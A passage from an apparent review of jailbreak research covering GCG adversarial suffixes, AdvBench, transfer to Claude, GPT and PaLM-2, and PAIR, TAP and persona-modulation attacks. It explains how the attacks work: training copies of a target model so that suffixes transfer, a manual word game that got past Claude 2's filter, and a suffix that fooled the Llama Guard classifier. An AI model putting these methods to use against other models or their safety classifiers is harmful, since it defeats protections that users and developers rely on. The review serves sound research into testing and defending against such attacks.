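This makes the search take much more computation. With 25 requests and two models, testing one swap takes 50 runs, so a full search could take up to 12.8 million. The true number is lower because requests are added gradually. But the attacker only has to run the search once, and then anyone can copy and paste the suffix. Training on several requests and models also makes the suffix less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them, and so more likely to work on a model the attacker can't inspect.

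Some of the suffixes contain fragments that make sense. One includes a garbled instruction to repeat the first sentence with a word of agreement, which is close to the goal the researchers had set. Kolter mentions another common fragment, an instruction to write the opposite afterwards, which is a trick people had already found by hand. The search had no human jailbreaks to copy, so it seems to have rediscovered some of the same weaknesses.

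### AdvBench and the results on open models

To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful strings, such as threats, and 500 harmful requests, which they call "behaviors". They wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, then showed these, five at a time, to a version of Vicuna without safety training and had it write more. The topics include discrimination, disinformation, cybercrime and dangerous advice.

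For a string, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs that exact text. For a request, any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success, and the researchers say that deciding this may take human judgment.

The table shows attack success rates on two open models with 7 billion parameters each. For the first two columns, the researchers ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and 100 requests. For the last two columns, they trained one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones.

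| Model | Method | Exact string | Single request | 25 training requests | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to break that AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on the requests. Llama 2 is the better test, and there GCG's shared suffix worked on more than twice as many new requests as AutoPrompt's. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, search among blends of tokens and then convert the result back into real tokens. Neither method got either model to output any of the exact target strings.

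On Llama 2, suffixes made for one specific request worked 56% of the time, but the shared suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to train it. This is odd, because a tailored attack should do at least as well. Adding requests gradually while training the shared suffix may help the search get past dead ends. The 84% also comes from a single suffix, so that run may have been lucky.

The choice of judge matters more for GCG than for most attacks, because the algorithm targets the opening of the reply. A model can begin by agreeing and then produce nothing harmful. Zou and colleagues required more than an agreeable opening to count an attack as successful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging replies by their opening words gave far higher success rates than having GPT-4o assess their meaning. It also reports that larger models resisted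 the white-box attack better than smaller ones.

### The same suffixes on Claude, GPT and PaLM-2

For the transfer attack, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. They trained two on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, using different random starts, and trained the third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco. They made a fourth by joining the three end to end. They then tried them on 388 AdvBench requests, with these success rates:

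| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
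| Success with any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Only Claude 2 shows the well-known gap between Claude and its competitors. Claude Instant, which the researchers call Claude 1, complied with 186 requests, about as many as GPT-4's 182. The attack arguably changed Claude Instant's behavior more, since without any suffix GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests and Claude Instant answered none. The study did not include Claude v1.3, so it can't show whether the first full-sized Claude would have behaved like Claude Instant or like Claude 2.

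The paper's introduction encouraged confusion by giving 2.1% as the rate for "Claude", and SC Magazine's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models* repeated this without naming the version. The paper's running text also gives rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which differ from those in its table. With the higher GPT-4 figure, GPT-4 would be somewhat more vulnerable than Claude Instant, but the two would still be far closer to each other than either is to Claude 2.

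For Claude 2, a rate of 2.1% means eight requests out of 388. If these requests were a random sample from a larger set, the true rate for the same four suffixes would probably lie between 1% and 4%. The suffixes are a greater source of uncertainty, because there are only four and one is made up of the other three.

On Claude Instant, the better Vicuna suffix worked on 10 requests (2.6%), while the suffix trained on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 146 (37.6%). Testing only the Vicuna suffixes would have made Claude Instant look almost immune, so a low transfer rate can mean that the attacker chose the wrong source models.

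The researchers trained only one suffix with Guanaco, too few to show that Guanaco caused the jump. Even their two Vicuna suffixes may have differed in strength, so some of the improvement could be luck. Adding Guanaco didn't help against every target, as the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. A fair test would need perhaps ten suffixes from each set of source models.

The suffix that worked on 146 requests with Claude Instant worked on only seven with Claude 2. The reasons may include how much each model differs from the source models, as well as its safety training.

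PaLM-2's 66% isn't comparable with the other rates. The researchers set GPT and Claude to give their most likely reply, so each suffix had one chance per request. PaLM-2 gave harmful replies more often with some randomness switched on, so they used that setting, collected eight replies for each suffix and counted a success if any was harmful. Across four suffixes, this gave the attack up to 32 chances per request on PaLM-2 and four on Claude 2.

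Joining the suffixes raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 80% but lowered it on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

A longer search doesn't always produce a suffix that transfers better. In one run the researchers tracked, success on the black-box models rose during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The suffix had begun to fit details of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models don't share. The suffixes in the table came from 500-step searches, so stopping earlier might have given higher rates on some targets.

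### The manual step that broke Claude 2

The automatic attack almost always failed on Claude 2, although the paper's first figure shows Claude 2, along with ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, producing a plan to destroy humanity. The Claude 2 example in that figure needed help from a person. The results for Claude 2 therefore don't support the figure's caption, which describes a single prompt that "consistently" gets past the safety training of all four models.

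Zou and colleagues played a simple word game with Claude 2 to prepare it for the request, then sent the request with a suffix. They call their successes with this method anecdotal, and don't report how many attempts they made or whether the game worked without a suffix. Disguising sensitive words had often been enough to jailbreak Claude v1.3, so the game may have contributed more than the suffix did. The researchers suspected that a separate filter on Claude's chat website was blocking some of their prompts, and the game seemed to get past that too.

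The researchers tested rewording more systematically on GPT-3.5. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and nearly all of the reworded requests then worked. They did not repeat this on the other commercial models, so nobody knows how much it would have raised the attack's success rate on Claude 2.

In his December talk, Kolter said he thought Anthropic had since added Claude 2's defense to Claude 1, which had become much harder to attack. He may have meant Claude Instant 1.2. His team could still break the model with a little work by hand, which made him doubt the defense. He thought optimization should always beat manual effort, so if an attack by hand works where the optimizer fails, the optimizer just isn't good enough yet.

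That argument is convincing for a white-box attack but weaker for Claude, because GCG optimized its suffixes against Vicuna and Guanaco, without any feedback from Claude. A person typing into Claude could see its replies and adjust, and might therefore do better than the program no matter how good the optimizer became. Still, an attacker can choose the easiest method, and Claude 2's resistance to the suffixes gave no protection against someone willing to combine them with a conversation.

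### Disclosure and the companies' response

The companies had little time to prepare. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods in the week of publication. They also shared the results with Meta, then released their code, the test set and some of the suffixes, but held back others to limit misuse.

Zou and colleagues defended the release on the project's website. They argued that the method was simple and similar ones already existed, so any determined team would have found it. People were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, so they judged the added harm to be small for the time being. They expected the danger to grow as companies let models act on their own, and they wanted to draw attention to the problem before that happened.

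The comparison with handwritten jailbreaks is only partly reassuring. On the same website, the researchers say that developers can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, while their program can produce a virtually unlimited number of attacks. If so, publishing the program made many more jailbreaks possible. A better defense of publishing it is that the stakes were low, since the chatbots of 2023 mostly offered information that people could find elsewhere.

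WIRED reported that all three companies had blocked the published attacks, but none had found a way to stop adversarial attacks in general. Kolter sent the magazine new suffixes that worked on ChatGPT and Bard and said, "We have thousands of these." The article mentions no new suffix for Claude.

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, told WIRED that the company was trying to strengthen the model's own guardrails and looking into "additional layers of defense". He conceded to Metz that there was "more work to be done". Neither article reports that he mentioned Claude 2's resistance to nearly all the automatic attacks.

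OpenAI said it was working on ways to spot unusual activity and quickly fix newly discovered weaknesses. Google told SC Magazine that it was adjusting Bard's safety classifier, a separate program that looks for attacks, and that it had a team testing new prompts. Google said it was also using Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic in which a model learns from written principles.

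By December, Kolter believed the companies had done little beyond blocking the exact string that appeared in press reports. He began his talk with a live demonstration on GPT-3.5, warning the audience that the attack worked only about half the time. It succeeded on the first try, with a suffix that also appears in the paper's appendix. The demonstration supports his view about ChatGPT but is not evidence about Claude.

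He also said the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT for a period about two months before the talk. The model would begin an answer, break off and decline to continue. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a system to check replies and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he couldn't confirm this.

### How the press and other experts reacted

Most coverage treated the chatbots as equally vulnerable. Metz wrote that anyone could now get "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information" from any leading chatbot. *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, from the Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, called existing safety controls "almost useless" against the attack and listed Claude among the models the attack broke, without mentioning the 2.1%. But Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* identified Claude 2 as the one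 exception.

Among the outside experts, Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who also worked at Google, told Metz that the study was "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its guardrails. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT told WIRED it was "extremely surprising" that an attack built on a generic open model worked so well on several companies' private ones. He wasn't surprised that language models had such weaknesses, since many other machine-learning systems do.

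The study also became part of an argument about open models. The Center for AI Safety said that one open model could endanger many closed ones, and criticized Meta for releasing Llama 2 freely. Solar-Lezama drew nearly the opposite lesson, that researchers can't study such weaknesses without open models. Both the attack and the research did depend on public weights. But public access to Vicuna and Guanaco gave attackers very little help against Claude 2, which complicates the Center's argument.

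Others questioned whether making chatbots refuse was the right goal. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WIRED that bad actors would get hold of AI anyway. He wanted safety researchers to put more effort into protecting likely targets, such as social networks facing a flood of disinformation. Dan McInerney of the security company Protect AI thought the companies could do more against attacks, but told SC Magazine that guardrails on controversial questions were "almost pointless" because users could get around them so easily and find the same information elsewhere.

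Kolter accepted much of this for chatbots. His demonstration had produced instructions for hot-wiring a car, and he said he had no idea whether they would work. He was more concerned about larger systems in which a language model reads material from strangers. An attacker could place a suffix in a web page or document and make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

He also warned against relying on a second model as a guard. When Meta released its safety classifier Llama Guard, his team ran GCG on it the same day. They found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, and the same string worked on other content. This was a white-box attack, since Meta had published the weights. A filter that a company keeps private would be harder to break this way, and Kolter agreed that such defenses make black-box attacks much more difficult.

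### Whether suffixes still transfer

Later evidence suggests that resistance to transferred suffixes is no longer unusual. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes GCG suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers used them for the kind of attack Kolter had worried about, in which hostile instructions reach an AI agent through the material it reads. They measured transfer only in cases where the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B.

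The suffixes succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2023 the suffixes had worked on nearly half the requests to GPT-4, so OpenAI's models seem to have caught up with Claude on this attack. The comparison is rough, because the later researchers used a single source model and a different task. A different source model might have given different results, as Claude Instant's jump from 2.6% to 37.6% suggests.

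In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever solved the problem that Zou and colleagues found. He pointed to its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that check for harmful content, as the most relevant work. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though it also refused many harmless requests. The testers were people who could not see the system's weights, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would fare against a gradient search run directly on them.

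## Why suffixes rarely transferred to Claude 2

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues warn against treating Claude 2's 2.1% attack success rate as a measure of its robustness. They built their suffixes mainly on Vicuna, whose developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna is therefore partly distilled from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, meaning that it learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. A model trained this way may pick up the original's weaknesses along with its knowledge, so an attack that works on Vicuna has a good chance of working on GPT-3.5. The same attack might fail on Claude 2 simply because Claude 2 is less like Vicuna.

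In the school example, suppose the pupil's free tutor at home had learned by copying the school's tutor. Tricks that fool the home tutor would probably fool the school's tutor too. They might fail on another school's tutor, even one just as easy to fool in other ways.

If suffixes rarely transferred only because Claude 2 was unlike Vicuna, an attacker could collect Claude 2's answers, train a copy on them and build suffixes against the copy. The copy would help much less if Claude 2 was itself hard to attack.

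The idea comes from research on image classifiers. A tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the altered picture often fools other classifiers too. This transfer is much more common between a model and its distilled copy than between models trained separately. One theory is that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but are easy to disturb, and that classifiers trained on similar data learn the same patterns. Language models mostly learn from similar text, so under this theory, suffixes should sometimes transfer to Claude, though less often than to GPT-3.5.

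### What the original success rates show

GPT-3.5 had the highest overall attack success rate of the five commercial models, at 87%, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for individual suffixes fit it less well. The better of the two suffixes built only on Vicuna worked about equally well on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. If resemblance to Vicuna were the main factor, it should have worked better on GPT-3.5, at least than on Google's PaLM-2.

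The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any suffix and PaLM-2 got eight tries at each. Even so, GPT-3.5 complied clearly more often than either only when the researchers added Guanaco to the source models or joined several suffixes.

Adding Guanaco as a source model made the attack far more effective on Claude Instant but hardly changed the result on Claude 2. Nothing suggests that Guanaco is a copy of Claude, so a source model doesn't have to be a copy of its target to be useful. The difference between the two results also suggests that something besides dissimilarity to the source models protected Claude 2, because Anthropic made both targets and they might be expected to be about equally unlike Vicuna and Guanaco. This is uncertain, since two models from one company can still differ greatly inside.

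Suffixes transfer less well late in a long search, which suggests that part of what they exploit is specific to the source model. This gives the distance explanation some support. But the effect applies to every target, so it doesn't explain why Claude 2 was so much harder to attack than GPT-4.

### Source models trained on Claude's answers

Zou and colleagues write that the "ultimate test" of their hypothesis would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether the attacks improved. They had already done part of this test. Their paper includes a chart comparing suffixes built on different source models, and the suffix with the highest success rate came from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs.

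The chart shows only an average over several black-box models, which can rise without any change on Claude, so it does not confirm this for Claude. If a new source raised the average over five targets from 30% to 36%, the gains across the five would total 30 percentage points. That total could come entirely from Claude 2 going from 2% to 32%, or entirely from GPT-3.5 going from 50% to 80% while Claude 2 stayed at 2%.

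A high average counts slightly against the hypothesis. A copy of Claude should be an especially good source of attacks on Claude, but there is no obvious reason for it to be the best source of attacks on models in general. Perhaps the Claude-trained models were harder to break, so only stronger suffixes worked on them.

A decisive test would need copies of at least two models. Researchers would build suffixes on a copy of Claude and a copy of GPT-3.5, then try both sets on both originals. If the hypothesis is right, each set should work best on the model its copy was trained to imitate. They would also need several suffixes from each copy, since single suffixes vary so much in strength.

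### Other source models and newer targets

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) built new suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chatbot. Llama 2 Chat is a very different source because it resists attacks far better than Vicuna. The new suffixes still worked on only 2.7% of 400 requests to Claude 2, which had complied with about 2% of the same requests without a suffix.

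The effect of the suffixes is easiest to see on 200 of these requests that, like those in AdvBench, have no accompanying document. The last column is in percentage points.

| Target | Request alone | With suffix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 55.8% | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 21.0% | 14.0 |
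| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 4.1 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 |

The two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the largest increases, which fits the hypothesis. But the suffixes had more effect on Claude 1 than on Gemini Pro or the June version of GPT-4, and hardly any effect on Claude 2. The original study also found a sharp difference between Claude 2 and an earlier Anthropic model.

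The Claude 2 figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 Chat all descend from Meta's LLaMA models, so Claude 2 may have been unlike all of them. Mazeika and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface applied filters they couldn't remove, so they couldn't measure the model's own resistance separately.

Chao and colleagues instead searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, then sent the prompts that worked to other models. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on both GPT-4 and Gemini. They never succeeded on Llama 2, Claude Instant 1.2 or Claude 2.1. Of the transfer results, these best fit the distillation hypothesis, since GPT-3.5, Vicuna's teacher, was the only one of these models on which the prompts often worked.

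The same results suggest that a newer GPT-4 had closed most of the gap with Claude. In the original study, the Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to the March 2023 version of GPT-4, while Chao and colleagues used a January 2024 version. The search succeeded on Vicuna for 56% of the requests, so 4% is only about two prompts, and GPT-4 and Claude are too close to rank.

Claude Instant's fall to zero means less, because the earlier version had also resisted suffixes built only on Vicuna. The suffix that had broken it was built with Guanaco, which Chao and colleagues didn't use.

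GPT-4's improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues' suffixes worked against GPT-4 Turbo on 22% of all 400 requests. That version was less than three months older than the one Chao and colleagues tested. OpenAI could have strengthened the model in between, but the studies also differ in method. Chao and colleagues used one source model instead of four, cut replies off at 150 tokens instead of 512, and chose a judge that misses many real jailbreaks.

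### A copy of a well-protected model

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, questioned whether suffixes transfer reliably. They ran GCG on 21 sets of source models, built three suffixes from each set, and tested them mainly on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the plain request. Suffixes from the original combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco did not, on average, raise the success rate on Google's Gemma 7B, Llama 2 Chat 7B or one version of Starling, an academic model.

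The models that resisted had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the others had only learned to imitate example answers, and suffixes often transferred to them. Anthropic also uses preference training, which may help explain Claude 2's low rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI uses it too, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is again the exception, as expected if Vicuna had acquired its weaknesses.

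However, the study also includes something close to the "ultimate test", and the result went against the hypothesis. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, to imitate the answers of Llama 2 Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, with an average of 0.2% harmful replies across five test sets, but it had not learned to resist suffixes, and GCG broke it within a few steps. Almost none of the suffixes from any of the source sets, including this copy, worked on Llama 2 Chat itself, so the copy was no use as a stand-in for attacking the original.

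Suffixes didn't transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are surely more alike than Vicuna and GPT-3.5. So similarity between models is not enough for suffixes to transfer when the target is hard to jailbreak.

Llama 2 Chat is an extreme case, though. Suffixes built directly on the 13-billion-parameter version raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect to transfer. The search for suffixes was also unreliable. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version, their three suffixes worked on an average of 38% of new requests, and the best worked on 60%. The single suffix behind Zou and colleagues' 84% therefore seems to have been unusually effective by luck.

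Without Claude 2's weights, no one can say whether it was as hard to attack as Llama 2 Chat. If it was, a copy of Claude might have helped attackers very little.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Researchers studying Claude and GPT could only guess how similar two models were. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured this similarity across 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

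A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, as it works toward a reply. Two prompts are close together in a model if their representations are similar. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts closest to it in each model. They then compared models by how often they agreed on these neighbors:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model.

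Suppose each prompt has only two neighbors. For a question about baking bread, the neighbors in one model are questions about soup and fried eggs, and in another they are questions about soup and buying flour. The models share one of the three distinct neighbors, so the similarity for that prompt is 1/3.

Angell and colleagues also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, but it varied widely between less similar ones, and some of those pairs still shared many weaknesses. Attacks can therefore transfer between models with a low similarity score, which is evidence against explaining Claude 2's low transfer rate by dissimilarity alone.

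The researchers then tested whether making two models more alike would make attacks transfer better. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, on the other model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. To preserve the student's safety training, they mixed in refusals it had written and never showed it the teacher's replies to harmful requests. With Google's Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

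After this training, GCG suffixes built on the students worked better on the teachers in all three pairs. This is the strongest evidence for the distillation hypothesis, because the researchers changed the resemblance themselves instead of comparing models that already differed in many ways. In practice, an attacker could also copy a closed model this way without sending it any harmful requests until the suffix was ready, which would make the preparation hard for the company to notice.

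However, the experiment only tests each student's suffixes, from before and after training, on that student's own teacher. It therefore doesn't rule out that training made the students better sources of attacks on any model. The chart with the Claude-trained LLaMA models could also be read this way.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the failed attacks on Llama 2 Chat either. Meade and colleagues collected one reply to each prompt. Angell and colleagues later collected ten and scored the most harmful one, which made a small improvement easier to detect. The models they targeted may also have been easier to jailbreak.

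Angell and colleagues conclude that companies need separate classifiers outside the model, since attackers can copy the model's own weaknesses. Their results support adding classifiers, but don't show that safety training is useless against attacks developed on a copy. Although copying increased transfer in their experiment, a well-trained target could still keep the final success rate low.

### What a suffix changes inside a model

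Ball, Hasrati, Kolter and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes transfer and others don't in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, or 10,000 suffixes per model.

Their explanation relies on a "refusal direction". To find it, they average a model's internal activity over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Moving the activity along this direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and moving it the other way makes it refuse less. The position of a prompt along the direction gives it a refusal score, and the effect of a suffix is

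push = refusal score without the suffix − refusal score with the suffix.

A suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers a request's score, so a suffix that takes a request from 8 to 3 has a push of 5. Suffixes with a large push were more likely to transfer, and requests with a low starting score were easier to jailbreak. A suffix built for one request was about as likely to work on a request with a similar meaning as on one with a different meaning.

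Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes can transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. A likely reason is that a suffix strong enough to break a hard model is more than strong enough to break an easy one. These models were small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the argument doesn't depend on their size.

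The same reasoning may also explain Claude 2's low rate in the original study. Vicuna is easy to break, so suffixes built on it may have been too weak for Claude 2, even if the two models were similar. Mazeika and colleagues' suffixes, which also had to work on Llama 2 Chat, provide a partial test of this explanation. They did no better on Claude 2.

The distillation hypothesis explains GPT-3.5's vulnerability better than Claude 2's resistance. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations probably inflated the attack success rate for GPT-3.5, and so the apparent gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But PaLM-2 and Claude Instant were vulnerable even though Vicuna wasn't trained on their outputs, and Claude 2 resisted suffixes that worked on both. Claude 2's differences from Vicuna may have contributed to that resistance, but they probably weren't the only cause.

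### Transferred suffixes on recent models

Evidence suggests that transferred suffixes rarely work on recent leading models. In the 2026 tests on AI agents, suffixes built on a small Qwen model transferred fairly often to other Qwen models but almost never to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. This fits the idea that related models share weaknesses, but the leading models' developers also had about two years to prepare for such attacks.

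The low rates on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are for suffixes built on an unrelated small model. An attacker who followed Angell and colleagues' method would first train that small model on the target's own answers, and the low rates don't show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would resist the resulting suffixes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

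## Attacks written by another language model, and a comparison on one test set

A person typing into Claude can learn from its refusals and improve the prompt, which GCG cannot do, but the process is slow. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues used a second language model to automate it. In their attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), this model writes prompts in ordinary English, often using a story or scenario to make the harmful request seem acceptable.

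PAIR rarely worked on Claude. But a month later, another group that used GPT-4 to write its attacks reported that Claude 2 gave harmful replies 61% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

### How PAIR works

PAIR uses an attacker model that writes prompts, a target, and a judge. For each harmful request, it runs this loop:

1. The attacker writes a short note on how to improve the attack, then a new prompt.
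2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the answer.
4. If the answer is a jailbreak, the search ends. If not, the attacker gets the prompt, the answer and the score, and tries again.

In one published run, the attacker tried to make Claude 2 write a phishing email. The first prompt failed, but the attacker then used a hypothetical scenario, and Claude wrote the email.

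PAIR runs many such conversations in parallel, with up to 90 queries per request in the revised study. The researchers limited each conversation to three rounds because, in a test on GPT-3.5, the attacker was most likely to succeed in the first or second round. Beyond 50 rounds, it tended to get stuck in a loop. PAIR therefore gains more from starting new conversations than from extending existing ones.

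The attacker's notes raised PAIR's success rate against Google's PaLM-2 from 56% to 72% of 50 requests. Vicuna wrote the prompts in that test. When GPT-3.5 replaced it, the success rate fell from 72% to 58%, although GPT-3.5 is the more capable model. Chao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has fewer safeguards against using unethical tactics. They rejected Llama 2 as an attacker because it often refused harmless prompts.

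### PAIR's results on Claude

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on two sets of requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Target | 100 requests, Llama Guard as judge | 50 AdvBench requests, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 73% (Gemini) | 72% (PaLM-2) |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Instant | 3% | 6% |
| Claude 2 or 2.1 | 0% (Claude 2.1) | 6% (Claude 2) |

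The AdvBench results come from the first version of the study, which allowed 60 queries per request. The revised version moves them to an appendix and labels the Google model Gemini. The label is almost certainly a mistake, since the numbers are unchanged and Google hadn't released Gemini by October 2023. The test used the original Claude 2, not Claude 2.1.

The gap between 0% and 6% doesn't show that Claude 2.1 was safer than Claude 2, because 6% of 50 is only three requests and Llama Guard misses nearly half of real jailbreaks. GPT-4 was also a questionable judge for the AdvBench test, because it both guided the search and decided the final result. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes in this setup.

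AdvBench is also repetitive. Chao and colleagues found 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 entries, which is why they picked a varied set of 50. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct requests in it. The two tests used different requests and judges, but in both, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on roughly half of the requests or more, and no Claude model on more than 6%.

PAIR has no source model. It attacks Claude directly and adjusts to Claude's replies, so its failure can't be explained by Claude being unlike Vicuna, which is one theory of why suffixes failed on Claude 2. Vicuna did write the prompts for the AdvBench test, and its training on ChatGPT conversations may have made it better at persuading OpenAI's models, but it did even better against Google's PaLM-2.

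Chao and colleagues also tried their successful prompts on other models. The roughly 30 prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4 worked 60% of the time on Vicuna, 43% on GPT-3.5 and 27% on PaLM-2, but never on Claude Instant or Claude 2. With so few prompts, the true rate on Claude could be as high as about 10%.

### Searching a tree of prompts

Each PAIR conversation is a single chain of attempts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns the chain into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of its current prompts. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator then scores the answers and keeps the best prompts for the next round.

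TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4, using an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60%, using 38. In separate tests on GPT-4 Turbo, writing only one variation at a time cut TAP's success rate from 84% to 48%, while removing pruning kept the rate within 12 points of the full method's but required nearly twice as many queries.

TAP's tree search didn't help against Claude 2. Mazeika and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on 400 requests, and TAP succeeded on 2.0% of them with Claude 2, compared with 4.8% for PAIR. With GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 43% and PAIR on 39%. To save money, the researchers used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker and evaluator instead of closed models, and they concede that this may have weakened the attacks.

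Researchers were still developing such searches in October 2026, when *TRAP* (2026) combined a tree with reinforcement learning.

The Claude 3 models of 2024 also resisted repeated rewording, but they were vulnerable when asked to improve an existing harmful answer. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) describes an attack that first refines the prompt, then asks the target to rate and enhance an existing answer. Refining alone worked on 68% of requests with GPT-4, while the Claude 3 models resisted it. When the researchers supplied harmful answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the rating stage succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3 Opus and more than 90% on the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

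When GPT-4's harmful answer was replaced with a harmless answer, a random one or a refusal, the attack's success rate on Opus fell to zero. Opus would extend harmful material but not produce it from scratch, which is less useful to an attacker who already has GPT-4's answer. Sonnet was weaker, with success rates of 60% to 84% even with these replacements.

### Persona modulation and the opposite result

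*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write jailbreaks based on role play. The method, persona modulation, steers a model into playing a character who would willingly give the harmful answer. To get disinformation, for example, the attacker might choose an aggressive propagandist.

Writing such a prompt by hand took the researchers between one and four hours. They automated the work with a single handwritten prompt that made GPT-4 act as their research assistant. For each of 43 harmful categories, GPT-4 wrote one question, invented five characters who would answer it, and wrote three prompts for each character. The researchers then collected three replies to each prompt from each target:

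43 categories × 5 characters × 3 prompts × 3 replies = 1,935 replies per model.

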